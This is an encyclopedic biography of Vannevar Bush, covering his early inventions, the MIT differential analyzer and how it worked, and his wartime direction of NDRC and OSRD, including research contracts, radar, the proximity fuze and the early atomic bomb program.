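# Vannevar Bush: engineer, MIT dean and director of American war research

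## How did Bush become an engineer, inventor and university leader?

Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) was an American electrical engineer and administrator. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he led the group that built the differential analyzer, a mechanical computer for solving differential equations. He also co-founded the company that became Raytheon. During the Second World War, he directed the civilian agency that organized American war research. In a 1945 report to the president, he argued for federal support of science in peacetime.

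### Education and the surveying machine

Bush, the son of a Universalist minister, grew up in Everett and Chelsea, Massachusetts, and tinkered in a workshop at home. He entered Tufts College, near Boston, in 1909. Tufts let students earn a bachelor's and a master's degree together in four years, and Bush left with both in 1913.

For his master's thesis, Bush built the Profile Tracer, a machine that drew the profile of a stretch of ground, meaning its height at each point along a line. Surveying a profile normally took several men in the field and tedious calculation afterwards. Bush's machine was a box slung between two bicycle wheels. As he pushed it along, a pen drew the elevation on a revolving drum. Wiesner (1979), in *Vannevar Bush*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, mentions a pendulum inside. A pendulum hangs straight down on any slope, so it shows how far the frame is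 tilting. To find the height, the machine had to combine the slope at each instant with the distance covered and add up the results, an operation called integration in calculus. Bush patented the device but could not persuade any company to make it.

A disc integrator did the adding, and his group at MIT later based the differential analyzer on the same mechanism. In *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer*, the historian Owens (1986) traces the analyzer and its relatives back to the engineering culture of Tufts, where the dean of engineering, Gardner Anthony, taught drawing as a language with its own grammar. Such influence is hard to prove, but it is consistent with the design of Bush's machines, which took in curves and drew their answers as curves.

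After Tufts, Bush tested equipment for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, for $14 a week. He moved to the company's plant in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, where the test men were suspended after a fire. He also worked as an inspector for the Navy, and in 1914 he went back to Tufts to teach mathematics.

Bush wanted a doctorate, partly so that he could earn enough to marry. Clark University gave him a $1,500 scholarship to work under the physicist Arthur Gordon Webster, but Webster wanted him to study acoustics and Bush quit. He then enrolled at MIT with enough savings for one year. In April 1916 he submitted a thesis on oscillating currents in electric circuits. His adviser, Arthur Kennelly, demanded more work. Bush refused, and the department chairman overruled Kennelly. Bush received his Doctor of Engineering, which MIT and Harvard then awarded jointly, within the year.

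### The submarine detector

Bush returned to Tufts as an assistant professor and also ran the laboratory of the American Radio and Research Corporation (AMRAD), a small company on the campus, backed by J. P. Morgan. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, he turned to detecting submerged submarines. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field around it, and Bush built a device to measure the disturbance. He worked on it at New London, Connecticut, where the Navy had an experimental station.

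The detector worked from a wooden ship but not from a steel one such as a destroyer, whose own hull also disturbs the field. Wiesner instead attributes the Navy's failure to use it effectively to faulty administrative coordination. Both explanations can be true, since engineers and naval officers could have settled the problem of steel hulls early on if they had coordinated better.

In his 1970 memoirs, Bush blamed the organization, writing that the episode had taught him "the complete lack of proper liaison between the military and the civilian" in developing weapons. He had by then spent years on that problem during a second war, so hindsight may have made the lesson seem clearer. The station at New London did get other equipment to sea. Days after the armistice, Vice Admiral William Sims, who commanded American naval forces in Europe, praised its work. Sims (1918), in *Naval Experimental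 Station, New London, Connecticut*, singled out a listening apparatus that could, in exceptional cases, work from a ship making twenty knots.

### From a refrigerator to Raytheon

In 1919 Bush joined MIT as associate professor of electric power transmission. He stayed on as a consultant to AMRAD, which had lost its war contracts and needed new products. One of its technicians, John Spencer, had invented a thermostatic switch that management did not want. Bush brought in Laurence Marshall, his former roommate at Tufts, to handle the business side, and they set up a separate company to make the switch. That company, later part of the Metals and Controls Corporation, soon took in more than a million dollars.

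In July 1922 Marshall, Bush and the physicist Charles G. Smith founded the American Appliance Company with $25,000 that Marshall had raised. According to Burgess (2009), a historian of Raytheon's semiconductor business, their first product was to be a refrigerator with no moving parts. It did not succeed, and the founders switched to a gas-filled radio tube that Smith had invented.

Radio sets of the time needed high-voltage direct current, which came from an expensive "B" battery. Household current could not replace the battery because it was alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Smith's S tube was a rectifier, which let current through in only one direction. With a few other parts to smooth out the pulses, it converted household current into the steady direct current a radio needed. Radio was booming, and owners could now plug in their sets instead of buying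 B batteries. The company took the name Raytheon Manufacturing Company in 1925.

Bush helped found the company and advised it on technical matters, but Smith invented the tube and Marshall led the business. Bush and Smith had published a paper on the new rectifier before the company existed. The venture made Bush wealthy and led to a friendship with Marshall, which lasted until they fell out over Raytheon's wartime patent claims.

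### Why MIT needed a calculating machine

Bush's main subject at MIT was the long-distance transmission of electric power. Power companies were investing heavily in new networks, and their engineers had to predict whether a line would stay stable when, for example, someone suddenly applied a voltage to one end. They could write down the differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change, but often could not solve them. For one important equation, Owens writes, engineers usually looked up values in tables, multiplied them, plotted the products by hand and measured the area under each curve with a planimeter, an instrument that measures an area as the user traces its outline. They then did another round of multiplying and adding curves.

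Early in 1925 Bush asked a graduate student, Herbert Stewart, to design a machine for the job. A colleague, Frank Gage, suggested treating the problem electrically, and Stewart saw that an ordinary watt-hour meter would work. This meter multiplies voltage by current and adds up the products over time. If the voltage follows one function and the current another, the meter gives the integral of the two functions' product. Stewart planned to read the dial at intervals, but Bush proposed connecting the meter to a motor-driven pen that would record the integral continuously. They called the machine the Product Integraph.

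Another student, Harold Hazen, then sketched a second stage that used a wheel and a disc. With two stages of integration, the machine could handle second-order equations, which involve the rate of change of a rate of change, such as acceleration. Bush saw how general the idea was and wrote a twenty-page memorandum on it. Hazen built the machine under Bush's guidance, and it solved most second-order equations to within several percent.

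In May 1928, the Franklin Institute gave Bush its Levy Medal for this work, with honorable mentions for Stewart, Gage and Hazen. Bush secured the money for the differential analyzer only around the fall of that year, though some accounts say the medal was for that machine.

### How the differential analyzer worked

The new machine, completed in 1931, cost MIT about $25,000. It was an analog computer, which represents quantities by physical magnitudes instead of digits. Eighteen long shafts ran down a table-like frame, and the operators assigned one to each significant quantity in the equation. The number of turns a shaft had made gave the value of its quantity. Ordinary gears multiplied by a constant, differential gears added two rotations together, and six integrators computed integrals.

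Each integrator had a horizontal disc with a small upright wheel resting on it. Call the radius of the wheel a, and its distance from the center of the disc y. When the disc turns through a small angle dx, the spot under the wheel moves a distance y dx. The wheel rolls with it and so turns through an angle of y dx divided by a. Meanwhile a screw slides the disc sideways, so that y keeps changing. The small turns add up, and by the time the disc has turned through x the wheel has turned through

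(1/a) ∫ y dx.

At the center of the disc, y is zero and the wheel stands still. On the far side of the center, the wheel turns backwards, so the mechanism can also handle negative values of y.

The weakness of this arrangement is that only friction at a thin steel edge drives the wheel, while the wheel's shaft has to move screws, gears and pens. Bush (1931), in *The Differential Analyzer*, reported that any load on the wheel caused an error, however small the load. For small loads, the error was nearly proportional to the load. He estimated that the machine needed about a pound-foot of torque from each integrator, but that the wheel could supply no more than a ten-thousandth of that without spoiling the result.

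Hazen suggested the solution, a torque amplifier that C. W. Nieman of the Bethlehem Steel Corporation had developed. It worked like a capstan on a ship, where a sailor pulls lightly on a rope wound around a turning drum and the drum hauls the heavy load. In the amplifier, a separate motor kept two drums turning in opposite directions, one for each direction of output. The integrator's wheel only had to tug on the end of a band wrapped around a drum. Friction tightened the band, and the motor supplied the force that turned the output shaft by the same amount as the wheel.

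The gain rises exponentially with the angle of wrap. For a band wrapped through an angle θ, with a coefficient of friction μ, the ratio of the two forces is e^(μθ). Bush's bands had two and a half turns, or about 15.7 radians. With an illustrative μ of 0.3, one band multiplies the force about 110 times, and two stages in series multiply it about 12,000 times. Bush used two stages, with silk-braided fishing line in the first and heavy cord in the second. At gains of around 10,000, the amplifiers tended to oscillate violently, "ending usually in disaster". A loose flywheel, rubbing against a felt washer on the output shaft, prevented the oscillation from starting.

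### A worked example

The simple equation y″ = −y shows how the parts fit together. It describes a weight bobbing on a spring, which pulls the weight back harder the further it is from its resting point. Suppose the weight starts at y = 1 with no speed, so y′ = 0. The setup needs two integrators, and a motor turns both discs through x.

1. Set the first integrator to a displacement of y. Its wheel gives the integral of y. A pair of gears reverses the direction, and the resulting shaft carries y′.
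2. Use that shaft to set the displacement of the second integrator. Its wheel gives the integral of y′, which is the change in y.
3. Connect the y shaft back to the first integrator, so that it controls the displacement there. This closes the loop and forces the shafts to obey the equation.
4. Before starting, place the first disc one unit off center, because y = 1, and center the second, because y′ = 0. Choose gear ratios that cancel the factor 1/a.

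When the motor starts, the second wheel is at the center of its disc and does not turn, but the first wheel turns, so y′ drops below zero. That pushes the second disc off center, so its wheel begins to turn backwards and y falls, slowly at first and then faster. A pen connected to the y shaft traces a cosine curve.

| x | y (position of the pen) | y′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.48 |
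| 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| 1.57 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 3.14 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Bush tested the machine with the same equation by plotting y′ against y, which should produce a circle. Slack between the gear teeth instead produced a spiral whose radius grew by about one percent per turn. He then added a "frontlash" unit, which moved the shaft ahead by the amount of the slack each time it reversed, and the pen drew closed circles. After an hour of running, a new circle differed from the first by about one percent.

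Real problems usually contained quantities with no neat formula, such as air resistance that varied in a complicated way with speed. An operator at a drawing board fed these values into the machine by turning a crank to keep a pointer on a plotted curve. Bush pointed out that an equation that was very troublesome on paper could be only a little harder to run on the analyzer than a simpler one.

### What the machine could solve, and who built it

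The machine could solve one sixth-order differential equation or, as Wiesner notes, three simultaneous second-order ones. This matches its six integrators, each of which could undo one order of differentiation. According to Tufts Now, the university's news site, the analyzer could solve equations with up to 18 variables, a number that probably comes from its 18 shafts. But the shafts carried intermediate results as well as variables, so their number is a poor measure of what the machine could do.

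Setting up a problem took several hours once the diagrams were ready, and a typical solution then took about ten minutes. In one early run the group produced about 100 solutions of a second-order equation in five days. Harder problems still took a lot of human labor. The physicists Georges Lemaître and Manuel Vallarta needed five staff members, eighteen students and thirty weeks to calculate the paths of cosmic rays in the Earth's magnetic field.

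The basic idea came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In 1876 he proposed linking integrators to solve differential equations, but nobody could then build an integrator that was both accurate and strong enough to drive other parts. Bush also had help building the analyzer. Stewart started the line of machines, and Hazen worked on nearly all of them. Murray Gardner and then Samuel Caldwell ran the laboratory where the analyzer was developed. Bush chose the problem, recognized which of his students' ideas could be generalized, and found the money.

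General Electric, the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground and several universities in the United States and Europe soon copied the design and built their own analyzers. Douglas Hartree, a physicist at the University of Manchester, made a working model largely out of Meccano, a children's construction set, for about £20.

### Later machines

Bush wanted an analyzer that could switch between problems without anyone rearranging shafts. The Rockefeller Foundation gave MIT $10,000 for a study in 1935 and $85,000 for construction in 1936. According to the Computer History Museum, the Rockefeller Differential Analyzer used punched paper tape and telephone relays to make its connections. It had about 2,000 vacuum tubes, 150 motors and 200 miles of wire, and weighed roughly 100 tons. Automatic control proved much harder than Bush had predicted, and the first demonstration, in December 1941, came two and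 a half years late. The machine then calculated firing tables and radar antenna profiles through the war, but by 1950 electronic digital computers had overtaken it and Caldwell was calling it "essentially obsolete".

In 1937 and 1938 Bush wrote memoranda on a digital machine, the Rapid Arithmetical Machine, which would take its program from punched tape and calculate with electronic circuits. By 1940 he expected it to multiply two six-digit numbers in about 0.2 seconds, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Vannevar E. Bush*. His colleagues built and demonstrated some of the circuits, but the project stopped in early 1942 when its engineer left to work on the atomic bomb. The design had no conditional branching, the ability to choose the next step according to a result, which later computers rely on. During the war Bush refused to fund an early digital computer, and he later disclaimed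 any real part in the computer's invention.

Bush's student Claude Shannon made a more lasting contribution to digital technology. Shannon arrived in 1936 as a research assistant to run the differential analyzer. In his master's thesis he showed that Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, describes circuits made of switches. Two switches in series act as "and" because current passes only if both are closed, while two in parallel act as "or" because current passes if either is closed. Engineers could therefore design and simplify switching circuits by calculation.

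Two other projects dealt with finding and decoding information. In 1935 the Navy's codebreaking office asked Bush to design an electronic codebreaking aid and paid him $10,000. The machine ran over budget, arrived in 1938 and was unreliable. In 1936 he began the Rapid Selector, which used photoelectric cells to scan a coded index and find documents on 35-millimeter microfilm. The patent office rejected his application, and work stopped when the Navy took the two men on the project for decoding duty. His continuing interest in finding information led to the memex, an imaginary research desk he described in 1945.

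### Vice president and dean at MIT

Bush taught throughout this period. He ran the introductory course in electrical engineering, wrote a textbook for it with William Timbie in 1922, and directed the department's graduate study and research. In 1929 he published *Operational Circuit Analysis*, a more advanced text with an appendix by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

Karl Compton, a physicist, became president of MIT in 1930 and began reorganizing it. He and Bush clashed early over limits on professors' outside consulting, and Bush lost. But they later worked well together, and in 1932 Compton made Bush vice president and dean of engineering. Wiesner says Bush became "virtually the operating executive" of the institute. His new duties took him away from the laboratory, so Caldwell took on more of the work on the Rockefeller machine.

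In October 1932 Bush attacked the way engineering schools examined students at a meeting of engineering educators. He said a student took forty or fifty separately taught subjects in four years, and sat about a hundred formal examinations and several hundred informal ones. "All but exceptional students become automatons," he said. He also thought the examinations were poor, because they tested students' memory for data that any sensible engineer would look up in a handbook.

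Bush's own idea of learning came more from the workshop. He liked to tell of a mechanic who had joined the analyzer project as an inexperienced draftsman and, with no formal teaching, learned differential equations by building and running the machine. When a professor got stuck on a problem, the mechanic could often find what was wrong. The Army later borrowed him to help build its analyzer at Aberdeen and proposed to pay him a machinist's wage, but Bush insisted that it hire him as a consultant.

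## How did Bush come to run American war research, and how did his agency work?

### President of the Carnegie Institution

In May 1938 Bush accepted the presidency of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization with an endowment of $33 million. It spent about $1.5 million a year on research, mostly at its eight major laboratories. According to Wiesner, Compton tried to keep Bush at MIT by offering to become chairman of its governing corporation, so that Bush could succeed him as president. But the Carnegie post came with wide discretion over research money and a headquarters a few blocks from the White House.

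Bush took office on January 1, 1939. He soon found that the institution was short of money, and had to ask the Carnegie Corporation, a separate foundation, for more. He also shifted its research toward the physical and biological sciences. Carnegie Science, the institution's current name, lists archaeology, the history of science and nutrition among the programs he reduced or ended. The cuts set American archaeology back by years. Bush saw little value in the humanities and social sciences, and later complained about researchers who interview people and write books that nobody reads.

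He also removed Harry Laughlin, who ran the institution's Eugenics Record Office and had campaigned for compulsory sterilization. Bush considered Laughlin a scientific fraud, ordered a review of his work and asked him to retire on an annuity. Laughlin reluctantly agreed. Some accounts date the request to June 1938, but Bush was not yet president, so 1939 is more likely. The office got a new name and much less money, and closed in 1944.

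### Learning how Washington worked

In August 1938 Bush had joined the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the federal aviation research body that preceded NASA. NACA's chairman fell ill, and Bush, as vice chairman, had to stand in. That December NACA asked Congress for $11 million to build a second laboratory, in California. The heads of Army and Navy aviation supported the request. In April 1939 Bush defended it before a Senate committee, his first appearance before Congress, but failed to persuade the senators. NACA got its laboratory only after further lobbying. Bush, who became chairman that October, later wrote that he had learned the "mysterious ways in which one operates in the Washington maze".

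Bush wanted a body modeled on NACA for weapons other than aircraft. Congress had set up NACA in 1915 as an independent agency under civilian direction. It received its own federal money, ran its own research and could sign contracts with universities and companies.

Bush had reason to think the country needed an agency for war research. In 1936 the Army's General Staff had halved its research and development money, believing that the Army's weapons were good enough. Bush made inquiries and found that officers had little idea what science could offer them and that scientists did not know what the officers needed. He had seen this with his submarine detector in 1917. He discussed the problem with Compton, with James Conant, the president of Harvard, and with Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences.

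The Academy already existed to advise the government on science, but Jewett thought it was the wrong body for this job. He compared it to "a doctor waiting for clients" because it could act only when an agency asked for help. Under a federal ruling, it also had to find its own working funds when it managed research for the government.

### The "end run"

Bush asked NACA's executive secretary, John Victory, to draft an act of Congress creating a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). After Germany invaded France in May 1940, Bush decided to go directly to President Franklin Roosevelt. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* credits Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins with arranging their meeting, while other accounts credit the president's uncle, Frederic Delano. On June 12 Bush brought Roosevelt a single sheet of paper describing the committee. Roosevelt wrote "OK–FDR" on it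 after ten minutes, according to Wiesner and Carnegie Science, or fifteen, according to others.

Roosevelt suggested that an order would be quicker than an act of Congress. He sent out letters of appointment three days later, and on June 27 the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries that dated from 1916, formally established NDRC. According to the historian Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, using the council was a fast way to give NDRC the legal power to sign contracts and easy access to the president's own funds.

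Bush was chairman. Each of the other civilian members took charge of a field:

- Compton: detection, controls and instruments
- Conant: bombs, fuels, gases and chemical problems
- Jewett: communications and transportation
- Richard Tolman, dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech): armor and ordnance
- Conway Coe, the commissioner of patents: patents and inventions

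The Army and Navy had one representative each.

Critics complained that a small group of scientists had made an "end run" around the established channels to get money and authority. Bush agreed in his 1970 memoirs: "That, in fact, is exactly what it was." He argued that the usual channels would have caused delay and might have deprived the group of its independence. Owens traces the phrase to a narrower complaint, that the founding order had left out Jewett and the Academy, an omission that Bush said was accidental. The broader complaint was also fair, since Congress had no vote on the new committee.

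### What NDRC lacked and what OSRD added

At its first meeting, on July 2, 1940, NDRC decided to contract out its research instead of building its own laboratories. It signed more than 200 contracts in its first year. By then Bush could see three gaps. NDRC left engineering development, the stage between a laboratory model and a product, to the Army and Navy, and this development lagged badly. It had no effective way to coordinate its work with theirs or with NACA's. It also did no medical research, although in most earlier American wars disease had killed more soldiers than combat.

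*Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on June 28, 1941, though Wiesner's memoir wrongly dates it to 1942. Under the order, OSRD's director answered to the president, and Bush took the post. NDRC became part of OSRD, and Conant became NDRC's chairman. OSRD also included a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR), led by the pharmacologist A. N. Richards. An Advisory Council brought together the heads of OSRD, NDRC, CMR and NACA with Army and Navy representatives.

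The order also gave the director the authority to sign contracts, which NDRC and CMR could now only recommend. OSRD could start work on a weapon whether or not the Army or Navy had asked for it. Congress now funded OSRD, so it no longer depended on the president's emergency fund.

Bush set overall policy and left the divisions to run themselves. He tested proposals by asking, "Will it help to win a war; this war?" When the members of one section resigned together, he told them that "one does not resign in time of war" and sent them back to work. The agency's headquarters was the Carnegie building, where he used the mahogany-paneled boardroom as his office and visitors had to walk its full length to reach his desk.

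### How a project moved through the agency

Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, have reconstructed the routine. Ideas came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces or an Allied government. A typical NDRC project then went through these steps:

1. One of NDRC's sections, made up of specialists in a field, worked out a proposal with military officers who knew the problem. It covered the plan, possible contractors, the likely cost and the time needed.
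2. The full committee voted on proposals at its weekly meeting.
3. Bush made the final decision. In urgent cases, a section could go straight to him and get an answer on the spot.
4. OSRD sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work began. The contract itself followed weeks or months later.
5. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well.

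To find contractors, NDRC surveyed the country's universities in the summer of 1940 and compiled a list of their facilities and staff, which people called "the Bible".

Much of this description comes from the 1948 official history by Irvin Stewart, OSRD's chief administrator. Gross and Sampat warn that insiders may have shaped their accounts to support their own policy aims. The letters of the Caltech chemist Linus Pauling provide a check on these accounts. According to the Wood Library-Museum's *Beckman D2 Oxygen Analyzer*, Pauling learned on October 3, 1940 that the military needed a way to measure oxygen in closed spaces such as submarines and aircraft cockpits. Six days later he described an idea for a meter in *Letter from Linus Pauling to James B. Conant* (1940). He and an assistant had a working prototype by about the start of November.

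The next stage was a version for the Navy's rebreather, a breathing apparatus that recycles exhaled air. Pauling discussed it by letter with NDRC in June and July 1941. On July 25 Bush authorized the work by letter and promised a formal contract for $4,250 as soon as possible. Almost seven months later, Pauling (1942) wrote to Irvin Stewart that the work was three-quarters done and the contract had still not arrived. He also asked to keep the old project number, because his priority certificate for scarce supplies depended on it. Work could start without a contract, as the official account says, but Caltech had only Bush's letter as a guarantee until the contract arrived. Pauling's group was still building improved meters under an NDRC contract in 1944.

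Once a device worked in the laboratory, OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to make enough units for a field test. One radar set might be enough, but a rocket test could require thousands of rockets. OSRD also learned to send scientists with the equipment, because military testers often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions.

### What the contract said

When the Navy bought equipment, it normally published full specifications, invited bids and made the winner post a bond. None of this suits research. In a December 1945 letter quoted by Owens, Bush explained to a senator that neither side knows what the researchers will find, how they will find it or what it will cost.

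OSRD's research contract therefore required the contractor instead to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. The performance clause described the goal in general terms and left the method to the researchers. They fulfilled the contract by applying their skills and reporting the results, even if they failed to solve the problem. The terms could be loose. In his request, Pauling promised one instrument and asked for the $4,250 without any fixed division between salaries and supplies.

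The historian Hunter Dupree called the research contract one of the great inventions of NDRC and OSRD, and credited lawyers rather than scientists. Irvin Stewart had received essential advice from Oscar Cox, a Treasury lawyer. Bush's contribution was to insist on contracting and defend the freedom that came with it, which he called "giving a man his head".

OSRD also paid overhead, a share of general costs such as buildings and administration that don't come from any single project. This was new for the government, and it kept universities from losing money on war work. MIT charged 50 percent overhead on its smaller contracts and negotiated a ceiling on overhead payments for all of them.

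Patents caused more trouble. NDRC's first contracts gave the agency sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often in fields where they had spent years and much of their own money. Under this clause, a company could lose the right to use its own employees' invention and see the government license it to a competitor.

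After long negotiations, NDRC offered a second version, known as the "long form." It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent, royalty-free license to use it for military purposes. NDRC had wanted the license to cover all government purposes. If the contractor chose not to file, the government could, and the contractor then received a free license.

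The original clause, now called the "short form", stayed in use where the government had paid for much of the equipment and staff. It covered the big university programs, such as radar at MIT and rockets at Caltech, and most medical research. Contracts on atomic fission began with the long form. When a bomb began to look possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure the patents for the government, and all the contractors agreed to switch to the short form.

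### A different method for medicine

Bush was at first reluctant to take on medicine. He wrote in his memoirs that doctors were more given to feuding than other people. He accepted the task only when he was sure that Roosevelt would support him in disputes with other agencies.

NDRC usually chose a problem and then looked for someone to solve it, while CMR mostly waited for laboratories to send in proposals. When nobody proposed work on an important problem, CMR approached suitable researchers itself. It passed the proposals it received to the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, where more than thirty committees of medical specialists reviewed them. The council gave each one a letter grade, and CMR usually funded those the council recommended. Bush again had the final say. Government agencies now use this kind of peer review routinely, but nobody had applied it to medical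 research on such a scale before.

### The size of the operation

OSRD and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By mid-1946 the total was more than $536 million, spread over more than 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat put this at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. CMR's budget was about a tenth of NDRC's.

The agency stayed small because contractors did the research. Gross and Sampat, following Irvin Stewart, give a peak of 850 full-time paid employees and 1,500 people in all. Owens, citing a later OSRD letter, gives 1,000 paid staff and 400 unpaid. By either count, the agency was much smaller than the MIT radar laboratory it funded, which had about 4,000 people.

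### Where the money went

A few institutions received most of OSRD's money, and several of them had close ties to the people in charge. Gross and Sampat compiled the totals from the agency's records.

| Contractor | Amount | Share of research spending | Tie to NDRC's founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% | Compton was president; Bush had been vice president |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% | Tolman was dean of the graduate school |
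| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% | Conant was president |
| Columbia | $27.1 million | 5.9% | None |
| Western Electric | $15.2 million | 3.3% | Part of the Bell System, whose research Jewett had led |

MIT, Caltech and Harvard together received 46 percent. Western Electric got more than any other company. The founders were helping to direct public money to their own institutions, and there was no competitive bidding to show whether someone else could have done the work better or for less. These figures do not prove favoritism, however, since a neutral committee would probably also have picked some of the country's strongest laboratories.

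Raytheon, which Bush had co-founded, posed a similar risk. But Owens thinks OSRD's most serious patent dispute may have been with Raytheon, which suggests that the company could not count on favors from Bush. The dispute is little evidence of how OSRD treated other contractors.

NDRC's leaders expected criticism for concentrating money and accepted it for the sake of speed. They preferred contractors who needed the fewest new staff, buildings and machines. Irvin Stewart wrote that the need for speed "hung like a sword over the head of the Committee". The main alternative was to build large new government laboratories, which would have taken time and pulled scientists out of universities and industry across the country.

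This is a good defense of the choices made in 1940, but it is weaker for the later years, because the radar laboratory at MIT started with about 20 scientists and hired nearly all the rest during the war. By then OSRD was creating research capacity at MIT and could have created some of it elsewhere. NDRC considered dividing the radar work among other universities, but decided that this would make the laboratory less efficient and complicate security and coordination.

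Owens makes a different criticism, arguing that Bush's approach of managing from Washington and leaving research in private hands was fast but encouraged arrangements between government and contractors to multiply beyond anyone's control, which later frustrated Bush himself. Gross and Sampat think OSRD is a useful model for a crisis that raises many urgent research problems at once, as the COVID-19 pandemic did, and often a better one than the atomic bomb project, which had a single goal. But they caution that its lessons may not apply everywhere, and they take no side on whether the government should steer research this way in ordinary times. They also note that capable laboratories are far more numerous now than in 1940.

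### The Navy and the draft

Bush had promised that NDRC would "aid and supplement, and not replace" military research. The Army mostly accepted this, but Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, who directed the Naval Research Laboratory and represented the Navy on NDRC, saw the committee as a rival and recommended abolishing it. Bush sought support from other Navy offices and won the dispute. The Navy placed Bowen's laboratory under its Bureau of Ships, and the secretary of the Navy put an unfavorable report in Bowen's file. Smaller difficulties continued throughout the war, partly because the services kept replacing the officers who worked with OSRD's divisions.

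The draft was a more direct threat to the research. Many of the contractors' scientists and engineers were men of military age, and by 1944 the Army was short of soldiers. OSRD requested deferments for 9,725 of its contractors' employees and obtained all but 63. According to OSRD's official history, *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968; first published in 1946), Germany instead drafted scientists by the thousand, and released several thousand of them to laboratories in 1943, too late to make much difference.

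## Which wartime decisions were Bush's own, and how did they turn out?

Bush decided which problems OSRD would take on, who would lead the work, and when to hand the largest project to the Army. He did not invent any of the agency's best-known weapons.

### Radar

Radar finds an object by sending out radio waves and detecting the echo. In 1940 most sets used wavelengths of a meter or more, which need a large antenna to form a narrow beam. A wavelength of about 10 centimeters would allow a set small enough for an aircraft. Alfred Loomis, who worked under Karl Compton at NDRC, had an experimental set at that wavelength, but it was too weak and his group could make no further progress.

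On August 31, 1940, Bush met Henry Tizard, who was leading a British scientific mission to the United States, and arranged meetings between the mission and NDRC. On September 19 the visitors showed the Americans a cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that generated about 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. With that much power, an aircraft's radar could detect a submarine's periscope at night.

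Bush decided to create a laboratory to exploit the magnetron, and NDRC gave it $455,000 for its first year. Loomis wanted the Carnegie Institution to run it, but Bush, who was the institution's president, persuaded him that MIT was the better choice. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, a working paper on the long-term effects of OSRD's research, write that Boston was not a center of electronics at the time, but MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more. It was also close to an airport and the ocean, where the group could test its equipment. They add that Bush's and Compton's ties to MIT may have played a part.

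Bush brought the British and American groups together, set up the Radiation Laboratory quickly and chose MIT to host it. British physicists had invented the magnetron, and the laboratory's staff designed the radar sets. The laboratory tested a radar in an Army aircraft on March 27, 1941, about six months after the Americans first saw the magnetron. It also developed the SCR-584, a mobile radar for aiming antiaircraft guns, and grew to nearly 4,000 people.

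### The proximity fuze

An ordinary antiaircraft shell exploded after a time that the gun crew set before firing. If they misjudged the time even slightly, the shell burst too far from the aircraft to damage it. A proximity fuze instead detects the target and sets off the shell nearby:

1. A small radio set in the nose of the shell sends out a continuous wave.
2. The target reflects some of the wave. Because the shell and the target are approaching each other, the reflection comes back at a slightly higher frequency.
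3. The outgoing and returning waves combine to produce a beat, whose frequency is the difference between theirs. For a closing speed v and a wavelength λ, this is 2v/λ. At an illustrative 600 meters per second and 1.5 meters, the beat is 800 cycles per second.
4. The beat grows stronger as the target gets closer. When it reaches a certain strength, an electronic switch fires the detonator.

The radio's glass vacuum tubes also had to withstand about 20,000 times the force of gravity when the gun fired, and then spinning 500 times a second inside the shell.

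NDRC began this work in August 1940 and gave it to a group called Section T, under Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution. In April 1942 Bush placed the section directly under OSRD and put a naval officer, William Parsons, in charge. Tuve continued to lead the research, which moved to the new Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. In a test that August, the cruiser *Cleveland* shot down three pilotless aircraft in succession.

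Bush's most important personal contribution was winning permission to use the fuze on the battlefield. At first the military allowed it only over water, where the enemy could not recover a shell that failed to explode. In late 1943 the Army got permission to use it over land, and in 1944 it proved very effective against the V-1, a German flying bomb, over England and Antwerp. Howitzers, which fire at targets on the ground, also had a version of the fuze.

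In October 1944 Bush urged the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to allow the use of the proximity fuze against German troops. He argued that Germany could not produce a copy before the war ended. The chiefs agreed to allow its use from December 25, but authorized it immediately when Germany attacked in the Ardennes on December 16. Bush was right. Germany surrendered less than five months later without producing a copy. By the end of 1944, factories were making 40,000 fuzes a day. Baxter, OSRD's official historian, ranked the program among the war's three or four greatest scientific achievements.

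### Penicillin

Bush had much less to do with penicillin, and left the direction of that work to A. N. Richards, who headed CMR. CMR supported the work that made mass production possible. It also backed attempts to make the drug synthetically, which failed despite early enthusiasm.

### The decision to pursue an atomic bomb

Bush had more influence over the atomic bomb than over any other weapon. Roosevelt had set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him about the military implications of atomic energy. In June 1940 he placed it under NDRC, where it reported directly to Bush. Bush removed its military members and added scientists, including Tuve and the chemist Harold Urey. For security, he barred foreign-born scientists from the committee and blocked further publication of uranium research. The bar was damaging because several of the field's leading researchers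 were refugees from Europe, although they could still work on the project.

On October 9, 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. He told them that a British committee had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and that he knew little about Germany's progress. Roosevelt approved a faster program. He restricted policy decisions to a small Top Policy Group of himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. Roosevelt never attended its meetings, so he depended heavily on Bush for information.

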